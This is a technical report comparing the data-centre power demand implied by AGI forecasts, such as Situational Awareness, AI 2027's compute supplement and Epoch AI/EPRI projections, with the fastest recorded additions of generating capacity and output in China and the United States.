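# Power Demand in AGI Scenarios Compared with the Fastest Electricity Build-Outs on Record

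## What the forecasts claim and how the comparison works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies trying to build it have made much of their progress by training larger models on more chips, which takes more electricity, so a forecast of AGI tends to include a forecast of power demand. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In mid-2026, AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The best-known AGI forecasts imply that data centres will need between about fifty and several hundred gigawatts by around 2030.

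Power systems have grown quickly before, and statistical agencies have recorded that growth by country for decades. This report divides the power that would have to be added each year under a forecast by the largest yearly addition ever documented. The ratio shows how far the forecast departs from past experience. The main difficulty is making the figures comparable, because forecasters count different things, cover different territories, and often use units that look the same but differ in meaning.

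### Who made the forecasts

*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Its power figures, from the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, are a simple extrapolation. Aschenbrenner observes that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about threefold a year. He starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which drew roughly 10 megawatts, and projects that power will rise tenfold every two years, reaching 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The headline figure is 100 GW for a single training cluster costing a trillion dollars or more. Aschenbrenner labels the numbers "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations" and thinks it fairly likely that AGI will need only a cluster of about $100 billion or less, so AGI may well come before the 100 GW cluster.

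The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a scenario that describes, first by season and then by month, how AI might overtake human ability by the end of 2027, and it has two alternative endings. Daniel Kokotajlo (also formerly of OpenAI), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for style, according to the project's *About Us* page. They offered the story as their best guess, but added in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

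*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projects that the world's AI chips will need about 60 GW by December 2027, including 50 GW in the United States and 10 GW for the leading company's chips. Dean derives the world total from the capacity of the chip supply chain, mainly advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and describes that part of the work as relatively independent of the scenario. The 60 GW projection could therefore hold even if the superintelligence in *AI 2027* does not arrive.

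Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, has published a series of reports since 2024 that make different kinds of claims. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) is a feasibility estimate of how large a training run the available power, chips and data would permit by 2030. It finds that power would permit a run of 1 to 5 GW at a single campus, or 2 to 45 GW spread across several American regions. Epoch AI based these ranges on the growth that utilities and independent analysts already expected, and conservatively assumed that supply would not grow faster.

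A year later, Epoch AI worked with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) on *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that forecasts power demand by extrapolating the growth of training runs. It projects that the largest will exceed 4 GW by 2030. In its summary, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 GW and warns that the forecast does not model in detail whether that much power could be supplied. In the newest forecast, Ostrovsky writes that all AI data centres in the United States together could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend holds.

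These differences in kind affect what a comparison with history can show. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate starts from utilities' own plans, so it would be surprising if it exceeded every precedent. An extrapolation from past growth in training runs has no such constraint and can exceed any past build-out of power plants. Dean's 60 GW falls in between because it accounts for limits on chip supply but not on power supply.

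### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A machine that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) uses 1 gigawatt-hour of energy in an hour. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Dividing a country's yearly generation in TWh by 8.76 therefore gives its average output in GW. *Situational Awareness* puts American generation at about 4,250 TWh a year, which is an average of 485 GW.

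Power plants can produce far more than they do on average. The most a plant can produce is its nameplate capacity, which is often confused with average output because both are measured in gigawatts. Average output is lower because plants stop for maintenance, gas turbines sit idle when demand is low, and wind and solar farms depend on the weather. Average output divided by nameplate capacity is the capacity factor. For the United States, Epoch AI compares average output of 477 GW in 2023 with roughly 1,200 GW of installed capacity, a capacity factor of 40 per cent. Capacity factors also change with economic conditions. American coal plants ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in 2008 and at about 50 per cent by the time Epoch AI wrote.

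Solar panels with 100 GW of capacity cannot power a 100 GW data centre that runs day and night. At an assumed capacity factor of 20 per cent, which is within the usual range for solar farms, the panels average 20 GW and generate about 175 TWh a year, while the data centre consumes 876 TWh. Supplying it from solar alone would take 500 GW of panels, plus enough storage to carry the midday surplus into the night. Gas plants running at a 90 per cent capacity factor would need only about 111 GW of nameplate capacity.

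The choice of denominator can also make one forecast look several times more extreme than another. Aschenbrenner describes the 100 GW cluster as more than 20 per cent of American electricity production, which is a share of average output. Dean describes 50 GW as around 3.5 per cent of American power capacity, which is a share of installed capacity. The percentages differ by a factor of nearly six, although the first figure in gigawatts is only twice the second. If Dean's data centres ran around the clock, they would use about 10 per cent of today's average output. Aschenbrenner's cluster amounts to about 8 per cent of installed capacity.

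### One cluster or all AI, one country or the world

A training cluster is the set of chips that train one model together, at one or more sites. Total AI power covers all AI chips in a country or the world, including those used to answer users' questions and run researchers' experiments. Power figures for both should refer to facility power, which is the power the whole data centre needs for chips, networking and cooling.

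AI power demand currently differs widely between a single data centre, a single company and the whole world. The largest single AI data centre in June 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 MW excluding cooling, according to Epoch AI. Cooling would bring it to a little over 1 GW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW across all its sites in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total at about 30 GW in the last quarter of that year. A forecast that "AI will need 10 GW" could refer to any of these quantities, and its implications for power plants depend on which one is meant.

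The forecasts sort as follows. A dash marks a quantity for which the source gives no comparable figure.

| Forecast | For | Largest training run or cluster | All AI, United States | All AI, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2030 | 1–5 GW on one campus, 2–45 GW spread out | about 30 GW | – |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | 2030 | 4–16 GW | over 50 GW | over 100 GW |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | end of decade | 10 GW | 100 GW | – |
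| Dean, 2025 | December 2027 | – (leading company: 10 GW in all) | 50 GW | 60 GW |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | 2030 | 100 GW | – | equal to all US generation, about 485 GW |

The bottom row is the easiest to misread because *Situational Awareness* has two tables, one for the largest cluster and one for all AI investment. For 2030, the total for all AI is almost five times the figure for the largest cluster. People who quote "100 GW by 2030" as the forecast for AI are quoting the figure for the largest cluster alone. Aschenbrenner expresses the total as a share of American electricity production only to give a sense of scale, and says in a footnote that not all of the demand will be in the United States.

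Forecasters disagree about how much of the world's AI power would be in the United States. Dean's figures put the share at 83 per cent, while Epoch AI's projection with EPRI assumes 50 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that builds on Dean's, puts it at a little under 70 per cent for 2031. The share matters a good deal when demand is compared with a national record. Demand of 100 GW worldwide could mean 50 GW of new load for American utilities or 83 GW, so comparing the whole 100 GW with an American record would overstate the difficulty.

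### The precedent ratio

The precedent ratio is the yearly addition a forecast requires divided by the largest yearly addition on record, with both in the same unit and for the same territory. A ratio of 0.5 means the forecast requires half the record addition, and a ratio of 3 means it requires three times as much. Even a ratio of 1 is demanding, because AI would use all the new supply from a record year, leaving none of it for factories, homes or electric cars.

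In a hypothetical example of the comparison, a country's AI data centres need 10 GW of facility power today, and a forecaster expects them to need 70 GW in three years, an average increase of 20 GW a year. The most nameplate capacity the country has installed in one year is 40 GW, most of it solar. Its largest one-year increase in average output is 8 GW.

- Capacity against capacity, the ratio is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5.
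- Average output against average output, with the data centres running nonstop, it is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5.

The country has therefore added twice the necessary generating capacity in a year, but it has never come close to adding the necessary annual output. The capacity ratio shows whether manufacturers and construction crews have worked at this scale. The output ratio is the better guide to whether supply can meet a load that runs day and night, so it carries more weight where the two disagree.

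The ratio also depends on whether it describes the whole period or only the steepest year. AI forecasts rarely grow in a straight line. If demand in the invented country rose by the same percentage each year, it would go from 10 GW to 19, then 37, then 70. The last year alone would add 33 GW, for an output ratio of 4.2. When growth comes mostly at the end, an average over several years makes the forecast look less demanding than it is in its steepest year.

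This report compares capacity with capacity and average output with average output. It does not treat a data centre's round-the-clock demand as equivalent to a solar farm's nameplate capacity. To compare average output, it assumes that data centres draw their full facility power all year, so 1 GW of facility power needs 1 GW of average output. Aschenbrenner makes the same assumption in converting 100 GW to 876 TWh.

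It is probably too high. EPRI defines power demand as the peak and notes that a 100-megawatt data centre will likely not draw that much around the clock. Epoch AI reports that data centres served by Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, draw 60 per cent of their capacity on average, while experts it spoke to put the general figure at 40 to 50 per cent. Most of the Dominion data centres did ordinary cloud computing, whereas owners of AI chips have strong reasons to keep them busy because they are so expensive. Even so, AI data centres may also run below capacity. The research firm Gartner expects AI-optimised servers to use 175 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. That is an average of 20 GW, in a year that began with about 30 GW of AI capacity already in place. Some of the gap, though it is hard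 to say how much, exists because Gartner counts servers while Epoch AI counts the entire facility, including cooling.

Readers who prefer a lower load figure can scale the output ratio in proportion. At 60 per cent load, the invented country's output ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The capacity ratio stays at 0.5 because the data centres' peak demand has not changed.

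## How a forecast of computing becomes a forecast of power

Most of the forecasts start with an amount of computing, whether a training run, a cluster or a supply of chips, and multiply it by the power needed per unit. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the amount of hardware that computes as fast as one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The result depends heavily on how many watts each forecaster assumes per unit. For example, 100 million H100-equivalents need 36 GW under one published assumption and 170 GW under another.

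### From operations to gigawatts

Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations. The conversion to power has two steps:

- chips = total operations ÷ (run length in seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation)
- facility power = chips × rated watts per chip × overhead

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. EPRI puts it at 30 to 40 per cent for most large training runs and finds no clear trend over time. Epoch AI used the same division to estimate the number of chips in its 2024 report, but warned that the result is too low for very large runs because utilisation falls as clusters grow.

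A chip's power rating covers only the chip, so a forecast of facility power has to add overhead. The server around the chip contains ordinary processors and networking hardware, the cluster needs switches and management machines, and the building needs cooling and loses some electricity in distribution. For Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rating by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for the other computing equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses. The product is 2.44, so a chip rated at about 1,200 W needs about 2,900 W of facility power.

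Published figures can refer to any of these layers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips it tracks would draw just over 10 GW before overheads. The world total of about 30 GW covers much the same chips, but Epoch AI multiplied their ratings by 2.5 to reach it. OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably refers to the layer in between, which includes all computing equipment but not cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives this reading a 90 per cent chance. If so, OpenAI's facility power would be 2.3 to 2.7 GW, because cooling and losses usually add 20 to 40 per cent.

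The formula gives peak power. Epoch AI estimates that average draw at the 99 AI data centres in its database is 60 to 80 per cent of peak.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, illustrates the steps. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, performing about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. There are 6.2 million seconds in 72 days, so each chip averaged 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision Meta used, so utilisation was 38 per cent. Epoch AI multiplied the H100's 700 W rating by 1.96 to account for servers and networking and by 1.2 for cooling, then rounded the result to 1,700 W. At 1,700 W each, 16,000 chips draw 27 MW.

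### Epoch AI's route from 27 MW to 6 GW

Epoch AI then estimated how much power the largest training run of 2030 would need. Training computation had been growing 4.1-fold a year, and six more years at that rate would bring the largest run to 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1 used. If nothing else changed, power would also rise 5,000-fold, to about 135 GW.

Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power needed. Chips had been getting 1.28 times as efficient each year, which compounds to about 4x by 2030. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast for the same power. Training runs had been lengthening by 20 per cent a year, which would make them three times as long, or about 216 days. Together these cut power by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives roughly 200, and 200 times 27 MW is a little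 under 6 GW.

The formula gives the same answer directly. At 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit precision, performing 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 216 days requires about 13 million H100-equivalents. With a fourfold efficiency gain, each needs 425 W instead of 1,700 W, so the total is 5.7 GW.

Of the reductions, the switch to 8-bit numbers has held up best. EPRI cautioned in 2025 that the full doubling might not occur, since lower precision can hurt training or utilisation, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the format as widely used for training at the major laboratories. The gain can happen only once, and Epoch AI did not assume a further move to 4-bit training.

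Longer training runs reduce power demand without reducing total energy use, because they spread the same work over more days on a smaller cluster. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 GW for the 2030 run assumes that runs will lengthen; if they did not, the run would need 17 GW. Epoch AI doubted that runs would ever exceed a year, because a laboratory that waited that long would miss out on better algorithms. EPRI, writing when the largest runs already took more than 100 days, assumed that they would lengthen by only 10 to 20 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, the 2030 run would need nearly 10 GW.

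The result is just as sensitive to the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training computation for frontier language models at 5x a year. Six years of growth at that rate, instead of 4.1x, would lead to a training run of about 6 × 10²⁹ operations, which would require 18 GW with the same 24-fold saving.

EPRI writes the same relationship in growth rates, with growth in power equal to growth in computation divided by the product of growth in run length and growth in efficiency. If computation grows 4x a year, runs lengthen by 26 per cent and efficiency improves by 40 per cent, power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x a year, close to the historical rate. Slower lengthening raises the median forecast to 2.6x a year. EPRI also points out that the method is weakened because the factors depend on one another. If runs stop getting longer, companies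 might build bigger clusters to compensate or settle for less computation.

### What each forecaster allows per H100-equivalent

Forecasts that start from a stock of chips skip the first step and depend entirely on the second. They count in H100-equivalents because chips differ so much in computing capacity. For example, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 per cent in number but doubled in total computing capacity from the second to the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

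An H100-equivalent measures speed relative to an H100. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's own speed too, so it reduces the number of H100-equivalents a training run needs but not the watts per H100-equivalent. Longer runs have the same effect. Therefore, only the fourfold hardware gain in Epoch AI's 24-fold reduction in power applies to a given stock of H100-equivalents.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent for every year from 2022 to 2030. He recognises that this is low for the H100 itself, citing an estimate of about 1,400 W from the research firm SemiAnalysis. He expects some further efficiency gains but thinks they will be limited once designers have finished specialising chips for AI. Roughly half the power in his H100 figure also goes to cooling, networking and storage, which a better chip does not remove.

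Aschenbrenner's method uses a constant power per H100-equivalent, which leaves out a decline that had already begun. It gives 10 MW for the GPT-4 cluster, or 1,000 W for each of the 10,000 H100-equivalents he counts in it. EPRI puts the cluster, which used Nvidia's older A100 chips, at 22 MW, or about 2,200 W per H100-equivalent.

Dean assumes that the power needed per H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kW in 2023 to 1.0 kW in 2024, 750 W in 2025, 700 W in 2026 and 550 W in 2027. The decline follows Nvidia's product line. Dean gives an H100 1,000 W of peak data-centre power, a B200 1,700 W for 2.5 times the computing of an H100, and a chip from the next generation, Rubin, about 3,300 W for six times the computing. The 550 W figure seems to describe only the chips installed in 2027. Dean projects 29 GW for the end of 2026, and adding 60 million H100-equivalents at 550 W each gives his world total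 of 62 GW. Across a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents, that total averages 620 W each.

EPRI reports that xAI's data centre in Memphis drew 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1,500 W each. It does not publish a figure for 2030, but it assumes that hardware improvements alone raise efficiency by 33 per cent a year. Over five years, that would cut the power needed for the same computing to about 360 W.

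The table applies each figure to the same 100 million H100-equivalents, the number Dean forecasts for the whole world at the end of 2027 and Aschenbrenner forecasts for a single cluster in 2030.

| Assumption | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power for 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, H100s in 2024 | 1,700 | 170 GW |
| EPRI, H100s in 2025 | 1,500 | 150 GW |
| Dean, 2023 | 1,300 | 130 GW |
| Situational Awareness, every year to 2030 | 1,000 | 100 GW |
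| Dean, whole stock at the end of 2027 | 620 | 62 GW |
| Dean, chips new in 2027 | 550 | 55 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | 425 | 43 GW |
| EPRI, 2030 | 360 | 36 GW |

Much of the spread arises because the forecasts are for different years, and no one expects new data centres to be filled with H100s in 2030. But even for 2030 alone, Aschenbrenner's allowance is more than twice Epoch AI's and nearly three times EPRI's.

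This partly explains the gap between two projections for 2030, Epoch AI's 6 GW training run and Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster. The cluster has about 7.5 times as much computing hardware as the training run needs, and Aschenbrenner assumes 2.35 times as much power per unit of hardware. Multiplying these two factors gives the 17-fold gap. With his chip count and Epoch AI's efficiency trend, the cluster would need about 43 GW.

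### Checking the assumptions against chips shipped in 2025 and 2026

The forecasts assume broadly similar rates of improvement in chip efficiency. EPRI cites two measurements: 26 per cent a year across 47 processors used between 2010 and 2023, and 40 per cent a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019. The second describes the relevant chips better but is uncertain, with a range of 30 to 60 per cent. Dean used 26 per cent, Epoch AI used 28 per cent, and EPRI used 33 per cent, the midpoint of the two measurements. Physical limits should not interfere with these gains before 2030. EPRI cites an estimate that current types of processor could still become at least 50 times as efficient.

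Blackwell has kept to this trend. It began shipping in late 2024, two years after the H100, and EPRI calculates from the chips' ratings alone that the B200 is 62 per cent more efficient, a gain of 27 per cent a year. The gain is larger when servers are included. Epoch AI puts the total power for computing equipment at 1,453 W per H100 and 2,090 W per GB200, which does the work of 2.53 H100s. The GB200 therefore needs 826 W per H100-equivalent, an improvement of 76 per cent in two years, or 33 per cent a year. Part of this improvement came from lower server overhead, as a standard H100 server draws 1.82 times the rating of its chips, compared with 1.53 times for the GB200. EPRI had been unsure whether this overhead would shrink at all, and any further reduction is limited because a server cannot draw less power than its chips.

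The starting levels are less accurate than the trend. Dean's 1,000 W of data-centre power for an H100 is below the 1,275 W per GPU that the server alone can draw. Epoch AI estimates the power of a whole facility by multiplying that of its computing equipment by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other operators. This gives 1,740 to 2,030 W for the H100 and 990 to 1,160 W per H100-equivalent for the GB200, while Dean's figures for the B200 work out at 680 W per H100-equivalent. Aschenbrenner's 1 kW per H100-equivalent is too low for the hardware of 2024 but about right for Blackwell chips such as the GB200.

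Dean's world totals also underestimate the power needed per chip. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents drawing 15 GW by the end of 2025, which implies 830 W each. The chip count was only slightly low, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the number sold through 2025 at 20.2 million. But those chips need about 30 GW, or nearly 1,500 W each. The 30 GW may be somewhat high, because Epoch AI derived its overhead from a GB200 data centre with the heavier cooling allowance and applied it to every chip. With the lighter allowance throughout, the total would be about 26 GW, or roughly 1,270 W per H100-equivalent, still about 50% more than Dean's figure.

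The efficiency of a whole fleet also improves more slowly than that of the newest chips, because companies keep older hardware running for years and some buy less efficient designs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2, which probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, needs about 1,330 W per H100-equivalent for computing equipment. That is far closer to the H100's figure than to Blackwell's.

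The power OpenAI's fleet uses per H100-equivalent seems to have fallen quickly, from about 1,560 W at the end of 2024 to about 1,090 W a year later, again excluding cooling. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI estimated the amount of computing from OpenAI's power figures and the specifications of the chips Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gives a similar amount of computing for 2025 but more for 2024, which would mean efficiency hardly changed. The error ranges are wide enough for either to be true.

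Dean's figure of 550 W depends on Rubin. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Rubin as of autumn 2026 and had booked no sales of it by the end of its July quarter, so most of the Nvidia chips reaching data centres in 2026 will have been Blackwells. If Rubin improves on the GB200 by 26 to 40 per cent a year over two years, it will need roughly 550 to 680 W per H100-equivalent. Dean's figure is at the favourable end of that range.

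By these numbers, the first 20 million H100-equivalents in Dean's 2027 stock need about 30 GW. The other 80 million would need 44 GW if they all matched his figure for Rubin and 86 GW if they were all GB200s. The total is between 74 and 116 GW, compared with Dean's 62 GW. If his forecast of chip production is right, his forecast of power is probably too low.

### How much power a trillion dollars buys

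The opposite objection applies to Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, that 100 GW is far too much power for the price. A 150 MW cluster of H100s cost about $4 billion. At that rate, a trillion dollars would buy 250 such clusters, which would need about 37 GW in total.

Other cost estimates also imply less power for the trillion-dollar cluster. EPRI reports an estimated cost of $7 billion for xAI's 150 MW cluster in Memphis. At the same cost per megawatt, the trillion-dollar cluster would need 21 GW. Epoch AI currently models the typical capital cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including chips, buildings and land, which gives 33 GW.

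The discrepancy arises because Aschenbrenner lets the cost of computing fall but holds its power constant at 1 kW per H100-equivalent. His GPT-4 cluster cost $500 million for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each, and his 2030 cluster costs $10,000 each, so the cost per gigawatt drops from $50 billion to $10 billion. In practice, cost and power have tended to fall together, because a chip that does more work per dollar usually does more per watt. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. Even the GPT-4 cluster fits this pattern if we use EPRI's figure of 22 MW, which puts its cost at about $23 billion per gigawatt.

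In his notes to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, he would expect developers to use the same amount of power and get more computing out of it. This is plausible for companies that want as much computing as they can get, and EPRI agrees that a breakthrough in efficiency could speed up the growth of computing instead of reducing demand for power. EPRI thinks this especially likely if power limits the size of training runs, although it sees the large data centres that companies already plan as some evidence that power is not the limit. Growth may be slowed by technical constraints, since a much larger run also needs more training data and more preliminary experiments.

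The reply about efficiency does not answer the objection, which is about money. A developer who insisted on 100 GW would pay about $3 trillion at Epoch AI's estimate of current costs. Aschenbrenner wrote "$1T+", which does not strictly exclude $3 trillion, but that is a much larger commitment than the one he describes.

If the budget stays at a trillion dollars, the cluster would have about 33 GW of power. That is enough to run 78 million H100-equivalents at the 425 W each that Epoch AI projected for 2030. The cluster would then have more than three-quarters of the computing Aschenbrenner forecast, using a third of the power.

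## The fastest additions of generating capacity and output on record

In 2025, China added 543 GW of generating capacity, about ten times as much as the United States added, but its customers' average power use rose by only about 56 GW. Most records for electricity supply show a similar gap, because new plants run for only part of the year and often replace output from older plants instead of adding to it.

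Average output can therefore mean either the recorded rise in output or the potential output of new plants. The recorded rise is the increase in annual generation, expressed in GW. It depends on demand as well as supply, because power systems store little electricity and generation grows only as fast as consumption. Potential output is the new plants' capacity multiplied by a capacity factor, or what they could supply if customers wanted all of it.

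### China's record year

China added 543 GW of generating capacity from all sources in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). China's National Energy Administration (NEA) recorded 315 GW of new solar capacity and 119 GW of wind, both records, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Coal and gas added about 93 GW, 75 per cent more than in 2024, according to The Sun Daily's *China's renewable energy boom sets new record in 2025* (2026). The remaining 16 GW or so was mostly hydropower and nuclear. The NEA counts rooftop solar panels as well as large power stations, and reports batteries separately.

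China is closing so few old plants that its gross and net capacity additions are almost the same. The NEA put total capacity at 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1 per cent in a year, a net increase of about 540 GW.

Converting the wind and solar capacity to average output requires a capacity factor, which follows from three published figures. Wind and solar produced 22 per cent of China's electricity in 2025, and their combined capacity reached 1,840 GW by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). National consumption was 10,368 TWh, as S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports. China trades little electricity with its neighbours, so consumption is close to generation. In full, the conversion is:

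- wind and solar output = 22% × 10,368 TWh = 2,281 TWh
- average output = 2,281 ÷ 8.76 = 260 GW
- average capacity during the year = (1,406 GW at the start + 1,840 GW at the end) ÷ 2 = 1,623 GW
- capacity factor = 260 ÷ 1,623 = 16%
- potential output of the new wind and solar = 434 GW × 16% = 70 GW

The true capacity factor was probably a little under 16 per cent. Developers finished much of the new solar before June, so average capacity over the year was above the midpoint.

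China's coal and gas plants run at about 48 per cent of capacity on average, so the 93 GW of new ones would supply 45 GW. The remaining 16 GW would add 6 GW at an assumed 40 per cent of capacity. Everything China built in 2025 could therefore supply about 120 GW, or about 160 GW if the new coal and gas plants ran at 90 per cent to serve a steady load.

The table applies the same capacity factors to the other years. The columns for 2023 and 2024 use the NEA's annual statistics, except for the 2024 thermal figure, which is calculated from the 75 per cent increase above.

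| Capacity added in China, GW | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 217 | 277 | 315 | 130 |
| Wind | 76 | 79 | 119 | 70 |
| Thermal (mainly coal and gas) | 58 | 53 | 93 | 70, together with the row below |
| Hydropower, nuclear and other | 9 | 20 | 16 | – |
| Total | 360 | 429 | 543 | 270 |
| Potential average output | 80 | 90 | 120 | 65 |

The 2026 column shows the totals at the end of October minus those at the end of 2025. The October totals appear in 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). The NEA rounds its monthly totals to the nearest 10 GW, so each entry could be off by several gigawatts.

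Even so, construction has slowed. The growth rates in the same release imply that China added about 400 GW in the first ten months of 2025, including nearly 260 GW of solar. Solar additions have since halved, while wind additions have held steady. Developers had hurried to finish projects before June 2025, when new solar and wind farms lost their guaranteed prices. To match the 2025 total, China would have to add 270 GW in the last two months of 2026, about twice what it added in the same months of 2025.

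### How much more electricity China generated

China's electricity consumption rose 5 per cent in 2025, or about 494 TWh. Spread over the year's 8,760 hours, that is the 56 GW mentioned above, less than half the potential output of the plants added that year.

The National Bureau of Statistics, 国家统计局 (2026), reported a lower figure for 2025. It put generation at 9,716 TWh, up 2.2 per cent, which implies a rise of 209 TWh, or 24 GW. But this series covers only companies above a certain size and leaves out many small solar installations, which have grown quickly. Its total is about 650 TWh below national consumption, so it is a poor guide to growth in the whole system.

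Much of the potential output of China's new plants replaced output from existing plants. In the first ten months of 2026, the average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 第一财经. Those months contain 7,296 hours, so the capacity factor fell from 36 to 33 per cent. Capacity grew 10.9 per cent over the year while running hours fell 8.2 per cent, which would raise output by about 1.8 per cent, the same increase the statistics bureau recorded for larger producers.

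Idle capacity is only a rough measure of what China could have supplied to new customers. Some solar output arrives at midday when the local grid cannot use or carry it, and operators keep some of the idle coal plants mainly as backup. Even so, a shortage of power plants clearly did not cause the slow growth in output in 2025 and 2026.

China's largest one-year rise in generation came in 2021. Output rose from 7,779 TWh in 2020 to 8,534 TWh in 2021, according to the statistics bureau's annual reports. The increase of 755 TWh is equivalent to an average of 86 GW over the year. The pandemic inflated the increase by holding down output in 2020, although generation still grew by nearly 4 per cent that year. The average rise across 2020 and 2021 was 59 GW a year.

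In 2024, China's generation grew 6.7 per cent to 10,087 TWh, an increase of about 633 TWh, or 72 GW averaged over the year. Growth had been slightly faster in percentage terms in 2023, so the 2024 increase was not a rebound from a slump. This makes it a better measure of an ordinary year in China than the record of 86 GW.

### The American gas boom

The United States had its own construction boom around 2000. Several states had opened their electricity markets to competition, natural gas was cheap, and new, efficient turbines were available. Independent companies ordered many gas plants, often without a committed buyer for the power. Additions peaked in 2002 at about 58 GW, of which 57 GW was gas.

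Total US generating capacity grew from 812 GW in 2000 to 978 GW in 2005, an average of 33 GW a year, according to the *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. Gas accounted for nearly all the growth. Capacity reached 1,039 GW by 2010, a net increase of 227 GW over the decade, or 23 GW a year. Gas contributed 186 GW of that increase and wind 37 GW, with small changes elsewhere.

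These totals already subtract retirements and use net summer capacity, which is the power a plant can deliver to the grid during the hot months when demand peaks and is usually lower than nameplate capacity. In 2024, for example, American developers opened gas plants with 2.5 GW of nameplate capacity and 2.1 GW of summer capacity, according to EIA's *Utility-Scale Capacity Additions, Retirements and Changes by Energy Source, 2024*.

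Generation grew far less during the boom than the new plants could have produced. Gas generation rose from 601 TWh in 2000 to 988 TWh in 2010, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. That increase of 387 TWh equals an average output of 44 GW, less than a quarter of the 186 GW of gas capacity built. Total American generation rose even less, by 323 TWh over the decade, which is an increase in average output of 3.7 GW a year. Demand had slowed, gas had become expensive, and many of the turbines were peaking plants meant to run only a few hundred hours a year.

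The potential output of the 2002 additions depends on the assumed capacity factor. At 90 per cent, 58 GW of plants would supply an average of 52 GW. This would require enough fuel and pipelines, and some of the peaking plants would be costly to run that much. At 28 per cent, the average for the whole gas fleet in 2010, they would supply 16 GW. The 52 GW figure is more relevant to data centres because their demand would be steady.

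### What the United States is building in 2025 and 2026

American developers added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Batteries made up 15 GW of the 2025 additions and 24 GW of those planned for 2026.

Batteries can store midday solar power for use at night, but they generate no electricity and lose some each time they charge and discharge, so they cannot raise average output. Excluding batteries, the United States added 38 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and planned to add 62 GW in 2026.

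The generating plants planned for 2026 consist of 43.4 GW of solar, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. American solar farms typically run at about 24 per cent of capacity and wind farms at about 34 per cent. If the gas plants run at 90 per cent, the potential output is 10.4 + 4.0 + 5.7, or about 20 GW. The capacity planned for 2026 exceeds the 2002 record by almost half with batteries and by 7 per cent without them, but its potential output is only about two-fifths that of the 2002 additions.

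The same method gives about 13 GW for the plants completed in 2025. Solar made up 27.2 GW of that year's additions, and wind and gas made up most of the remaining 11 GW in roughly equal parts.

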